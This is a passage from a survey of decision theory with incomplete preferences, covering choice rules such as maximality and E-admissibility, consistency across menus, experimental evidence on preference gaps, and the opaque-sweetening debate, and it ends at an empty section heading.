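Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a parallel result for beliefs in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose an agent has one utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions. If an option is not best on any of these distributions, some mixture of E-admissible options has higher expected utility on all of them. The result can fail if the set is not closed. They construct a set that lacks one boundary distribution, the only one on which a certain option would have tied for best. That option is not E-admissible, but no mixture beats it on every distribution in the set.

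The coin argument supports E-admissibility only if the set of functions includes all the averages. Suppose the student also has an offer M that scores 6 on each function. Like the mixed job, M is best at equal weights but not on u₁ or u₂. If her set contained only those two functions, E-admissibility would rule out M, although she strictly prefers it to a fair coin between L and P. Adding the averages solves the problem. The problem is harder to solve for an agent whose beliefs and values are both imprecise, because an average of two expected utilities may not come from any probability–utility pair, as with the student's parents.

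Another objection is that if the coin selects L, the student can still take J, and she does not prefer L to J. The coin is better than J only if she will abide by the result, and nothing in her ranking of the three jobs makes her do so. Defenders of J can therefore accept the scalarisation theorem and deny that the coin is available to her.

The theorem also depends on how the functions treat strict preference. Suppose the pairs of income and writing scores available to the student fill a quarter of a disc with radius 10. The option (10, 0) is maximal, because all the others have a lower income. But no weight w below 1 makes it the best option, because near that corner she can gain writing while losing almost no income. If we add u₁ itself to the set to include this option, we also let in options from other menus that are not maximal, because u₁ is not order-preserving. According to Evren,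 Aumann showed that when a menu consists of all the mixtures of finitely many lotteries, the maximal lotteries are exactly the ones that maximise some order-preserving expected utility function, so this difficulty cannot arise.

The student's maximal options can also change abruptly. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) describes a shopper whose two utility functions for quantities q₁ and q₂ of two goods are q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. She has one unit of money, the first good costs 1, and the second costs slightly more. Spending everything on the first good is maximal, since any other purchase scores lower on the first function. This remains true as the price of the second good falls towards 1. At a price of 1, however, she can buy a unit of the second good instead, which scores the same on the first function and higher on the second, so her old choice is no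 longer maximal. Such jumps are one drawback of keeping weak preferences closed. They cannot happen if her strict preferences are open, as in Evren's theorem.

### Strong maximality, intervals and worst cases

If an agent's preferences are not transitive, one option can be maximal and another not, even though she is indifferent between them. In an example by Bradley, a teacher has only rough marks for three pupils.

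| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject when their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and level with her in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked because neither is clearly better at either. Ann and Carol are both maximal. Bradley thinks the teacher should not choose Carol, because she should not choose Bob and ranks Carol equally with him.

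Under his alternative rule, strong maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that she ranks strictly below another. She then eliminates any option if she is indifferent between it and one already eliminated, and repeats this step until she can eliminate no more. Here only Ann remains.

The example is not a strong reason to adopt the rule. Like law and poetry, Bob and Carol are each better in one respect, which is a typical reason for a gap. If the teacher leaves them unranked, her preferences are transitive and she has no reason to eliminate Carol. With transitive preferences, strong maximality permits the same options as maximality, because anything strictly preferred to an option x is also strictly preferred to any option indifferent to x. So both rules permit all three of the student's job offers.

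Strong maximality is more useful for showing what is wrong with the complete ranking that van Hees and colleagues discussed, on which A+ is better than A but poetry (B) is indifferent to both. Maximality permits A+ and B. Strong maximality eliminates A because A+ is better, B because it is indifferent to A, and A+ because it is indifferent to B, so no option remains. Bradley proves that every finite menu has a strongly maximal option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent, which this ranking is not. Suzumura proved that a ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one if and only if it is consistent in this sense.

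Other rules use only the lowest and highest scores that an option can have. Under interval dominance, the choice rule that matches the interval model, an agent rejects an option only if another option's whole interval lies above its own. Across all the weights, L and P range from 0 to 10 and J stays at 4, so the ranges overlap and all three are permissible. If the coin, which stays at 5, is also available, J is no longer permissible. But the rule is as lenient as the interval model, which left A and A+ unranked, so the student could accept a law job L− with scores of 9 and 0 even when L is available.

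Worst-case maximisation (Γ-maximin) requires an agent to take the option whose lowest score is highest. The student would have to accept J, the one offer that E-admissibility forbids. Schervish and colleagues give an example with the same pattern for beliefs. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. If the probability of the event is anywhere from 25% to 75%, the lowest expected payoff is 0.25 for each of the first two bets and 0.4 for the third. Worst-case maximisation permits only the third, E-admissibility permits only the first two, and maximality permits all three. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) also compares these rules with Γ-maximax, which selects the option with the highest best case, either L or P for the student.

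When values are imprecise, the result of worst-case maximisation depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding 5 to every writing score does not change the student's preferences. The scores become (10, 5) for L, (0, 15) for P and (4, 9) for J. The lowest scores are now 5, 0 and 4, so she would have to take L instead of J. Interval dominance has the same defect, since the coin's range after the shift is 5 to 10, which overlaps J's. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid it, because adding a constant to all the scores on one utility function leaves every comparison on that function the same. The problem does not arise when only the probabilities vary, because a single utility function then puts all the scores on one scale.

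The usual argument from sure losses does not help to choose between the rules. Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent who follows maximality, E-admissibility or worst-case maximisation never accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, provided she accepts each bet only when the rule requires it over not betting. If a set of bets guaranteed a loss, then under every probability distribution in her set, at least one bet would have a negative expected value, and none of the rules would require her to take that bet.

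### Consistency across menus

Another way to compare the rules is to see how what they permit changes as the menu changes. Economists use three main conditions.

- Contraction: if an option is permissible in a menu, it is permissible in any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion: if an option is permissible in each of two menus, it is permissible in the menu that combines them.
- Beta (a condition introduced by Sen): if two options are both permissible in a menu, then in any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is.

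Maximality satisfies contraction because removing options from a menu cannot add one that is strictly preferred to those that remain. It satisfies expansion because if no option in either of two menus is strictly preferred to a given option, none in the combined menu is. But it violates beta. L and P are both permissible when they are the only offers. If the law firm adds L+, with scores of 11 and 0, P is still permissible but L is not.

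This is the small-improvement argument in terms of choice. A rule violates beta if it permits both L and P, but forbids L and still permits P when L+ is available. Bradley thinks this is "as it should be". He also reports Sen's result that choices satisfying contraction and beta reveal complete and transitive preferences, provided that at least one option is always permissible. Demanding beta therefore gives no independent argument for completeness, since someone who thinks the student may have a preference gap has already rejected beta.

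E-admissibility satisfies contraction, since an option that is best on some utility function in a menu is also best on that function in any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains the option. It violates beta for the same reason maximality does. It also violates expansion. J is better than L only when the weight on income is below 0.4, and better than P only when the weight is above 0.6. J is therefore permissible when offered with either one alone, but not when all three are offered, because no weight meets both conditions.

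*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012) cites a theorem by Thomas Schwartz. If an agent always has a permissible option, her choices satisfy contraction and expansion if and only if they are the maximal options for some strict preference relation without cycles. E-admissibility violates expansion, so we cannot recover the choices it permits from any set of preferences between pairs of options. The student may choose either offer from each pair of L, P and J, which suggests that she has no preferences among them, but she may not choose J from all three.

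This violation is less puzzling if the student can randomise. Combining the menu of J and L with the menu of J and P then also lets her toss a coin between L and P, which neither menu allowed. J is permissible in each of the smaller menus but not once the coin toss is available.

| Rule | Permits from L, P, J | Permits when the coin is added | Contraction | Expansion | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
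| Maximality | L, P, J | L, P, coin | yes | yes | no |
| Strong maximality | L, P, J | L, P, coin | yes | if preferences are transitive | no |
| E-admissibility | L, P | L, P, coin | yes | no | no |
| Interval dominance | L, P, J | L, P, coin | yes | yes | no |
| Worst-case maximisation | J | coin | yes | yes | yes |

Only worst-case maximisation satisfies all three conditions, because it gives each option a fixed number, its lowest score, and so ranks all the options. As Schervish and colleagues note, that ranking violates independence. L and P tie with a lowest score of 0, but mixing each of them equally with P breaks the tie, since the mixture of L and P has a lowest score of 5 and the mixture of P and P is just P. E-admissibility respects independence in the sense that if two options are not E-admissible, neither is any mixture of them, since the mixture can't score higher than the better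 of the two on any function.

The three conditions are open to doubt. A polite guest may take a biscuit when two are left but refuse the last one, which violates contraction. Sen argues more generally that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. One can reply that taking the last biscuit is a different option from taking one of two, and that contraction should apply to options described in this fuller way.

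An observer can also use the failure of beta to distinguish gaps from indifference. Bradley suggests inferring indifference between two options only if, in every menu that contains both, either both are permissible or neither is. Adding L+ makes L impermissible but leaves P permissible, so the student has a gap between L and P. If no menu includes L+ or another option that beats only one of the pair, the observer would mistake the gap for indifference. The observer must also know which options the student's preferences permit, but usually sees only which one she takes.

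### Settling on one option

Even after applying a rule, the student may have several permissible options, and she can accept only one job. The way she chooses among them can give her a complete ranking. Suppose she picks exactly one option from every finite menu and her picks satisfy contraction. If she picks X over Y and Y over Z, she must pick X from all three, because by contraction picking Y would mean picking Y over X, and picking Z would mean picking Z over Y. By contraction again, she picks X over Z. Her picks therefore fit a complete, transitive ranking without ties. If she never picks an option when she strictly prefers another on the menu, this ranking also preserves all her strict preferences.

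A rule for choosing among maximal options can therefore avoid a complete ranking only if its choices depend on the menu, the starting point, the occasion or chance.

A simple method is to fix an order-preserving secondary criterion, such as the average with 55% of the weight on income. Choosing the maximal option with the highest average is then the same as maximising the average over the whole menu. The student therefore behaves as if her preferences were complete, although she may regard the weight as arbitrary and still have no mental ranking of law and poetry.

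A criterion that is not order-preserving can produce cycles. Suppose the student resolves gaps in her preferences by accepting whichever offer arrived first, and the offers arrived in the order A, B, A+. She picks A over B and B over A+ because they arrived earlier, and A+ over A because it pays more. If she has all three offers, she eliminates A because A+ pays more, then picks B because it arrived before A+, although she would pick A if she had only A and B. Evren notes that economists use two-stage procedures of this kind to explain intransitive choices.

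In Levi's own theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, an agent first limits herself to E-admissible options and then considers other matters, such as security. Suppose the student ranks her E-admissible options by their worst cases. When she can choose only between J and L, both are E-admissible, and she takes J because its worst case is 4 and L's is 0. When P is also available, J is no longer E-admissible, and she may take L. L is permissible in the larger menu but not in the smaller one, so the two-stage procedure violates contraction. The procedure does not give her a complete ranking, but it makes her choice between J and L depend on whether she also has an offer to write poetry.

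She could also pick arbitrarily, perhaps L today and P tomorrow. This requires no ranking of the two, but others may misread her choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people whose choices between pairs of answers train an AI system. The system assumes that each person always prefers one answer. Someone who has to choose between answers she can't compare may pick at random and reverse an earlier choice, which would look irrational under that assumption.

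Randomising by a fixed plan raises a different problem, because the plan is itself a lottery, and she may prefer another lottery to it. If the student gives each of L, P and J a one-third chance, her expected score is about 4.67 on both functions, and she would prefer a fair coin between L and P. Restricting herself to E-admissible options does not remove the problem. If M, the job that scores 6 on each function, is available, then L, P and M are all E-admissible, but she strictly prefers M to the fair coin. By scalarisation, a maximal lottery is best on some weighted average of the two functions, which requires every option it might select to be best on that same average. So she should toss a coin only between options that tie for best at a single exchange rate. L and P tie at equal weights, but when M is available no rate makes them both best. The rate can still differ between menus. If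 L scored 12 for income instead of 10, the tie with P would occur at a weight of about 0.45.

Another rule is for the agent to keep what she has unless she strictly prefers an alternative. Gerasimou adopts this rule, which other economists trace to Herbert Simon and Truman Bewley, and adds that she must not strictly prefer anything else on the menu to the alternative she moves to. A student who has accepted L keeps it when poetry becomes available, and one who has accepted P keeps it when law does. The result depends on where she starts, so the rule does not rank law and poetry. It does not always settle her choice, because she may strictly prefer two new offers to her present job but not rank them against each other. The rule can also keep her in a poor position. If she works as a journalist, which scores 4 on each function, she will refuse both L and P, although tossing a coin between them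 would be better than staying.

The student might also put off the choice. In one version of Gerasimou's theory, an agent picks an option only if she strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it and strictly prefers it to at least one of them. If L and P are the only offers, neither meets the second condition, so she picks nothing. If the law firm adds the worse job L−, she picks L, because L is better than L− while P is not better than anything on the menu. Psychologists have observed people choosing this way, but it is hard to defend as a norm, since a firm could get her to accept its offer by adding a job she would never take. The procedure violates contraction too. Suppose she has L, L−, P and a slightly worse poetry post, P−. Both L and P are permissible. If L− is withdrawn, only P remains permissible, though L itself has not changed.

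Gerasimou treats deferral as the absence of a choice, rather than as an extra option, "none of these", on every menu. Adding this option, Gerasimou argues, makes sensible behaviour look inconsistent. Suppose that an agent takes an option only if she strictly prefers it to all the others. Offered L and L−, she takes L, so she appears to prefer L to "none". Offered L and P, she takes nothing, so she appears to prefer "none" to L. In Gerasimou's view, though, she has not compared L with having no job and found it worse.

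That is a reasonable description of what she has compared, but waiting still has consequences. If waiting would leave her with scores of −1 on both functions, she strictly prefers each offer to it, so waiting is not maximal. If waiting scores 1 on both functions, it is maximal, but tossing a coin between L and P is much better. Waiting may score higher if better offers are likely to arrive. Its scores should already include those prospects, so she can assess it by the same rules as L and P.

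## Evidence of incomplete preferences in people's choices

A person who has to choose picks something even when she cannot rank the options. If the student chooses law over poetry, an observer cannot tell whether she prefers law, thinks the two equally good or cannot rank them. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that this is a minor difficulty if we assume complete preferences, because her choice then reveals a weak preference. Without that assumption, her choice shows only that she does not strictly prefer the option she rejected. Evidence of incomplete preferences has to come from a pattern of several choices, or from an experiment that lets people do something other than choose.

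### A criterion for telling gaps from indifference

Economists usually test choices against the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). If a person rejects an option from one menu, WARP requires her to reject it from any other menu that also contains an option she found permissible in the first. In effect, a rejected option must be worse than every permissible one.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, weaken this axiom. Their version requires only that when an agent rejects an option from a menu, the menu contains at least one permissible option in whose presence she never finds the rejected one permissible. On finite menus, choices satisfy the weaker axiom if and only if they are the maximal options of some reflexive and transitive preference relation, which may be incomplete.

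The table illustrates the difference using the student's two law jobs and poetry. It lists the options she would be willing to choose from each menu, given that she prefers A+ to A.

| Menu | If she is indifferent between A and B | If she leaves B unranked against both law jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+, B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+, B |

An observer can't tell from the first two menus whether she has a gap, but can from the last one, because in the right-hand column A is no longer permissible but B still is. This failure of beta also violates WARP. Her choices satisfy the weaker axiom, because A is never permissible when A+ is available. If she were willing to take only B from the full menu, her choices would violate both axioms, because she would reject A+ even though she ranks no permissible option above it.

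As in the small-improvement argument, these choices are evidence of a gap only if we assume transitivity. If no option like A+ is available, Eliaz and Ok treat the person as indifferent between the two options. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this convention does not further restrict choices, because any choices that fit an incomplete preference also fit one without such hidden gaps.

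*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a design that lets subjects select several options from each menu, so that experimenters can observe more than a single pick. At the end, the experimenter draws one menu at random. A subject who selected everything on it receives one of the options at random. A subject who selected only some of the options chooses again, and loses part of her money if she now takes one she left out. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), 282 subjects chose among bundles of gift cards and could select several at once.

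### Paying to postpone a choice

Someone who prefers one of two options, or is indifferent between them, seems to have no reason to pay to postpone the choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone choices between risky prospects and sure amounts until a later session, at a small cost. Subjects did postpone choices even when they had to pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". The usual finding that people are averse to risk still held after allowing for incompleteness.

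Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a preference for flexibility. Maximality does not imply such a link. A subject who pays to wait and then takes either the lottery or the sure amount could have had the same option immediately for free, so she gains nothing by waiting if she will never be able to rank the two. She may pay because she expects to make up her mind, or because she finds the decision unpleasant. But someone with complete preferences may also pay if she expects to learn about her future tastes.

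*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose among headsets with people who could defer the choice until the end of the experiment at a small cost. According to Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, 35% of subjects used the option to defer, and the choices of those who could defer were more coherent. Most subjects who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, not by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than utility maximisation did. In this model, a person chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the others.

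Some of this hesitation may come from inexperience. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany fifteen menus of money lotteries, five times each, and let them avoid any choice at a small expected cost. Few did, mainly when no lottery was plainly better or the lotteries were complicated. By the last round, 57.5% of subjects chose as if they had a strict, complete and transitive ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first round, although they had received no feedback. About a quarter behaved like utility maximisers in all 75 decisions, and about half of these revealed at least one indifference. So an experimenter who treats every reversal of a choice as a sign of incomplete preferences will overestimate how common they are.

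### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl used a list of choices in which a person with one definite probability for each event could be indifferent in at most one row. Each of the 21 rows offered two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and a subject won €15 if a ball of her chosen colour was drawn. Urn A's composition was known, and it went from all red in the first row to all black in the last in steps of five balls. Urn B's composition was unknown and the same in every row. Instead of choosing an urn, a subject could tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for her.

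A subject who assigns urn B a single chance of winning is indifferent in at most one row. If the student thought that chance was between 40% and 70%, as with her book, Bewley's rule would not rank the urns in the five rows where urn A gives a chance from 45% to 65%. About half of the subjects chose the random device in more than one row.

Cettolin and Riedl tested several other explanations. To test whether subjects treated nearby probabilities as the same, they estimated how each subject weighted probabilities from her valuations of 33 other lotteries. The tendency was too weak to explain the result. To check for carelessness, they ran a second experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, and subjects hardly ever chose the random device more than once. In a third experiment with a larger prize on the unknown urn, many subjects again chose the device repeatedly, and the changes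 in choices were largely those expected under imprecise beliefs. In the published article, Cettolin and Riedl also exclude intransitive indifference and describe the subjects' behaviour with a variant of Bewley's rule.

A liking for chance itself is harder to rule out. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 70% of subjects varied their choices when they faced the same decision repeatedly. People may do this because they enjoy gambling or because they prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone. Nielsen and Rigotti read the published article as attributing some of the randomising to gaps in preferences and some to a preference for randomising. The design can also miss gaps, since a subject who cannot rank the urns may just pick one.

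### Asking people whether they can rank two gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti let people directly report gaps in their preferences. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Each subject compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed gambles. In each comparison, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them.

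Subjects knew that a procedure would estimate their preferences from their rankings and use the estimate to pick a gamble for them in another comparison. The procedure ignored comparisons that they said they could not make. Subjects therefore had a reason to rank gambles when they could and not to guess when they couldn't.

Of these subjects, 39% reported a gap at least once, but gaps occurred in only about 3% of all comparisons. The subject with the most gaps reported 17 in 50 comparisons. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% called the two equal and fewer than 1% said that they could not rank them. Subjects tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and to report gaps when the payoffs were further apart.

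Another check does less to separate gaps in preferences from indifference. If a subject cannot rank a gamble against the fixed one, she should not prefer the fixed one to a third gamble that pays more than the first whatever the word is. When subjects had a strict preference in such cases, it followed this rule 87% of the time, compared with 89% when they had called the first gamble equal to the fixed one.

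The gaps came mostly from tastes, in this case attitudes to risk. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, against 36% of those who were sure. Two further groups, of about 150 people each, learned the exact probability, and 37% of them reported a gap. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl, who found almost no repeated use of the random device when all probabilities were known. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since at a rate of 3% per comparison, a list of 21 rows would contain less than one gap on average.

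A person who answers "I don't know" may have no ranking or may not have worked it out. Nielsen and Rigotti tested 200 more people on some comparisons with hidden payoffs or payoffs written as formulas, and the share reporting at least one gap in their preferences rose to 76%. They take this as evidence that people use "I don't know" as intended. But someone who cannot work out what a gamble pays may still have complete preferences over payoffs.

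In another part of the experiment, the same subjects had to rank one gamble higher every time. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they were free not to rank. Since 95% of subjects made at least one reversal, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98% have gaps in their preferences, including ones they are unaware of. This is weak evidence, because if every answer had an independent 14% chance of flipping, almost everyone would make at least one reversal in forty comparisons, even with complete preferences. Reversals also clustered in the comparisons that other subjects found impossible to rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two fixed gambles. This is better evidence, though it could partly reflect gambles that subjects do rank but consider nearly equal.

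Forced choices were also less transitive. Violations made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when subjects could leave pairs unranked, or 3.3% if violations involving indifference are also counted. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere left unranked or called equal, but so did 22% of the transitive patterns. Unranked pairs and indifference therefore account for only a small part of the difference.

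### What budgets and vote shares can identify

Most choice data come from people who had no opportunity to report a gap in their preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided 50 budgets among three securities. Exactly one security would pay, and prices changed from budget to budget. One security had a one-third chance of paying, and subjects did not know how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two.

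Suppose a subject has 12 to spend on two securities (the figures are invented). When the first security costs 1 and the second 2, she buys two of the first and five of the second. When the prices are swapped, she buys five of the first and two of the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 9. If her preferences were complete and she preferred more to less, she would have to rank each bundle above the other. Dembo and colleagues interpret such pairs, which violate WARP, as failures of completeness. They interpret longer cycles that contain no such pair as failures of transitivity, because complete but intransitive preferences can produce them.

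Of the 154 subjects, 134 violated WARP at least once, and 25 had cycles of the second kind. The violations were mostly small. Cutting each budget by 3.6% would have removed them for the median subject, whereas the example above needs a 25% cut. Violations were about as common among 168 subjects who knew all the probabilities, which fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that imprecise beliefs are not the main source of gaps.

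These violations identify the failing axiom only if subjects choose without error and the other assumptions hold. Careless choices can produce both kinds of violation, and so can preferences that are transitive but incomplete. For example, suppose a person prefers one bundle to another only if it contains more of some security and no less of any other. Every way of spending her whole budget is then maximal, so any pattern of such choices is consistent with her preferences. Dembo and colleagues conclude that both completeness and transitivity fail, and call for a testable theory that drops both.

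Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, ask what we can infer about preferences when we know only how many people chose each option. They use the interval model and assume only that nobody picks an option when she strictly prefers another. If 60% of voters choose one of two candidates, the share who strictly prefer that candidate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, because some or all of the voters who chose that candidate may have had no ranking. The data are therefore consistent with everyone having complete preferences and with everyone having incomplete ones.

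We can narrow the range if something changes people's choices without changing their preferences. Suppose the candidate gets 60% of the vote when listed first and 55% when listed second. At most 55% of voters can strictly prefer her, since the others did not choose her when she was listed second, and at most 40% can strictly prefer her opponent. So at least 5% had no strict preference. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply this reasoning to two Ohio Supreme Court races in 2018, in which the order of names varied by precinct and the ballot did not show parties. The order made a noticeable but small difference. Following common practice, they treat exact indifference as too unlikely to matter. A sceptic could reply that voters who knew nothing about either candidate were indifferent and took the first name.

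### How common gaps are and whether they are mistakes

Estimates of how many people have gaps depend heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10% of subjects were undecided in experiments by Cohen, Jaffray and Said in the 1980s, in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". When Cubitt and colleagues let subjects say that they were unsure but still made them choose, 87% said so at least once. Most studies find that a substantial minority of people have some gaps, but that gaps are rare in any one comparison between simple gambles for money. We may learn little from these experiments about choices like the student's, because gambles for a few dollars differ from each other in fewer ways than law and poetry do.

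How often people have gaps in their preferences does not show whether those gaps are rational. Subjects in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment failed 11% of the time to prefer a gamble that paid more in every case, but that is no reason to think such failures are rational. If gaps were rare, they could still be rational, since people might complete their preferences with an arbitrary rule of thumb.

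Several of these experiments found that people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose, but both sides can accept that result. Someone who thinks gaps in preferences are rational can say that forced choice causes the inconsistency. A defender of completeness can say that the gaps cause it, and that many real choices cannot be postponed. Deciding between them requires knowing how a rational agent with gaps should choose when she has to, and the experiments show only how people do choose.

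## Gambles between unranked outcomes

An agent with incomplete preferences sometimes has to choose between gambles whose outcomes she does not rank. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described such a choice, in which two plausible lines of reasoning lead to different answers.

Let B+ again be poetry with a small prize, and suppose it scores 2 for income and 7 for writing. The student must choose one of two gambles, and a fair coin toss will then determine her career.

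| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected u₁ (income) | Expected u₂ (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | A (6, 2) | B (2, 6) | 4 | 4 |
| sweetened | B+ (2, 7) | A+ (7, 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both gambles give her an even chance of law and poetry, but the sweetened gamble gives her the better version of each career, which seems a good reason to take it. However, she will get B+ instead of A if the coin lands heads, and A+ instead of B if it lands tails. She does not prefer B+ to A or A+ to B, so she knows in advance that she will not prefer the career she gets from the sweetened gamble to the one she would have had from the plain gamble. Philosophers call this case opaque sweetening.

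### Stochastic dominance and statewise maximality

The argument for the sweetened gamble relies on stochastic dominance. As usually defined, this requires an agent to prefer gamble G to gamble H if, for every outcome X, G gives her at least as high a chance as H of something she ranks at least as high as X, and for some X, G gives her a higher chance. Here, both gambles give the student a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and likewise for B. Only the sweetened gamble gives her any chance of something at least as good as A+ or B+.

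Jeffrey Russell has shown that this definition fails when preferences are incomplete. The following case is adapted from Lederman's illustration of the problem. A raffle can award a bicycle, a guitar or both, and the student does not rank the bicycle against the guitar. Raffle R gives her both with probability 70% and nothing otherwise. Raffle S gives her the bicycle, the guitar or both, with a one-third chance of each. R gives her a higher chance of something at least as good as the bicycle (70% against 67%), and the same is true for the guitar. R also gives her a higher chance of getting both (70% against 33%). The original definition therefore requires her to prefer R, although R may leave her with nothing and S never does. On the corrected definition, G dominates H only if we can divide both gambles into pieces and match them so that matched pieces are equally probable, she weakly prefers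 each piece of G to its match in H, and she strictly prefers at least one. The sweetened gamble meets this condition, because we can match A+ with A and B+ with B.

Any agent whose preferences have an expected multi-utility representation must prefer the sweetened gamble. Every function in her set assigns A+ at least as much utility as A, and B+ at least as much as B, so it gives the sweetened gamble at least as high an expected utility. Since she strictly prefers A+ to A, some function assigns A+ more utility than A and therefore gives the sweetened gamble a higher expected utility. Independence and transitivity also imply this preference, because replacing A with A+ in an even mixture improves it, and then replacing B with B+ improves it again. Anyone who permits the plain gamble must reject one of these conditions, or hold that something matters about a gamble besides the probabilities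 of its outcomes.

The argument for permitting the plain gamble relies on a different principle, which Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call statewise maximality in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If an agent may rationally have preferences on which, in every state of the world, she does not prefer G's outcome to H's, then she may rationally not prefer G to H. Manzini and Mariotti, who represent preferences with intervals, use a similar axiom. If an agent ranks neither X against Y nor V against W, then she does not rank a mixture of X and V against the same mixture of Y and W. Their axiom leaves the two gambles unranked, and Lederman reports that they recognised it is unnatural in cases like this one.

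### The case for permitting either gamble

Miriam Schoenfield defended a version of statewise maximality in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Francis and Gustafsson reconstruct the best argument for it from two premises, which apply to the student as follows.

1. She may be certain that, if she knew how the coin would land, she would not prefer the sweetened gamble.
2. If she may be certain of this, she may lack that preference now.

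Francis and Gustafsson accept the first premise, assuming that learning about the coin does not change how she ranks the careers. They reject the second and reply to two arguments for it.

The first argument, which Hare discusses, is that the student may always defer to a fully informed version of herself who has the same preferences over careers. Francis and Gustafsson reply that she should not always do so. Suppose one gamble gives her A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. She should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows that her informed self will prefer one to the other. The principle also fails if we limit it to attitudes that determine what she may choose. If she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, she knows that her informed self will prefer one of the bets to not betting, but she should still not bet if the odds are poor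 enough.

A defender of deference therefore needs a reason to treat a *lack* of preference as special, and the student's case does not suggest one. Her informed self would lack a preference for the sweetened outcome however the coin lands, but for different reasons, much as she would prefer a different bet in each state. After heads, the reason is that law pays more than poetry, and after tails, it is that poetry offers better writing.

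The other argument, which Schoenfield makes in terms of value rather than preference, is that we care about gambles only because we care about what we end up with, so rationality should not require the student to prefer the sweetened gamble if she knows it will not get her a career she prefers. Francis and Gustafsson agree that a theory of choice should serve an agent's preferences over final outcomes, but they dispute what this implies.

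### A cycle of preferences

One way to let only final outcomes matter is to compare gambles state by state, treating a state as neutral if the agent has no preference between the gambles' outcomes in it. This supports statewise maximality, but it also supports strict statewise maximality, on which an agent must prefer G to H if she prefers G's outcome in some state and does not prefer H's outcome in any state. Francis and Gustafsson show that the strict principle produces preference cycles. The following example has three gambles over three equally likely states.

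| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The student prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1, because A+ is better than A, and she has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states. The principle therefore requires her to prefer G₁ to G₂. It also requires her to prefer G₂ to G₃, because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁, because of state 3. Yet each gamble gives her a one-third chance of each of A+, A and B, so an agent who cares only about her chances is indifferent between them. Ralf Bader proposed a similar argument earlier, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that his published example does not produce a cycle.

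Ryan Doody rejects the strict principle but accepts that, in the circumstances it describes, the agent is *permitted* to choose G over H. This allows the student to choose either gamble in any pair of the three without giving her cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson object that Doody's reasons for permitting her to choose G are also reasons to prefer it. Doody's view is more stable than this objection suggests, since a choice can be permissible merely because nothing counts decisively against it. But this kind of permission does not help much with opaque sweetening, where the question is whether the better versions of both careers count decisively against the plain gamble.

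Francis and Gustafsson propose another way to let final outcomes matter. On their view, any consideration in favour of a gamble must come from considerations in favour of its outcomes, such as income or fulfilment, and these still count when the agent has no overall preference. In the running example, income favours the plain gamble by 4 if the coin lands heads and the sweetened gamble by 5 if it lands tails. Writing favours the sweetened gamble by 5 on heads and the plain gamble by 4 on tails. Each consideration favours the sweetened gamble overall, so features of the careers alone give the student a reason to prefer it.

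### The argument from swapping outcomes

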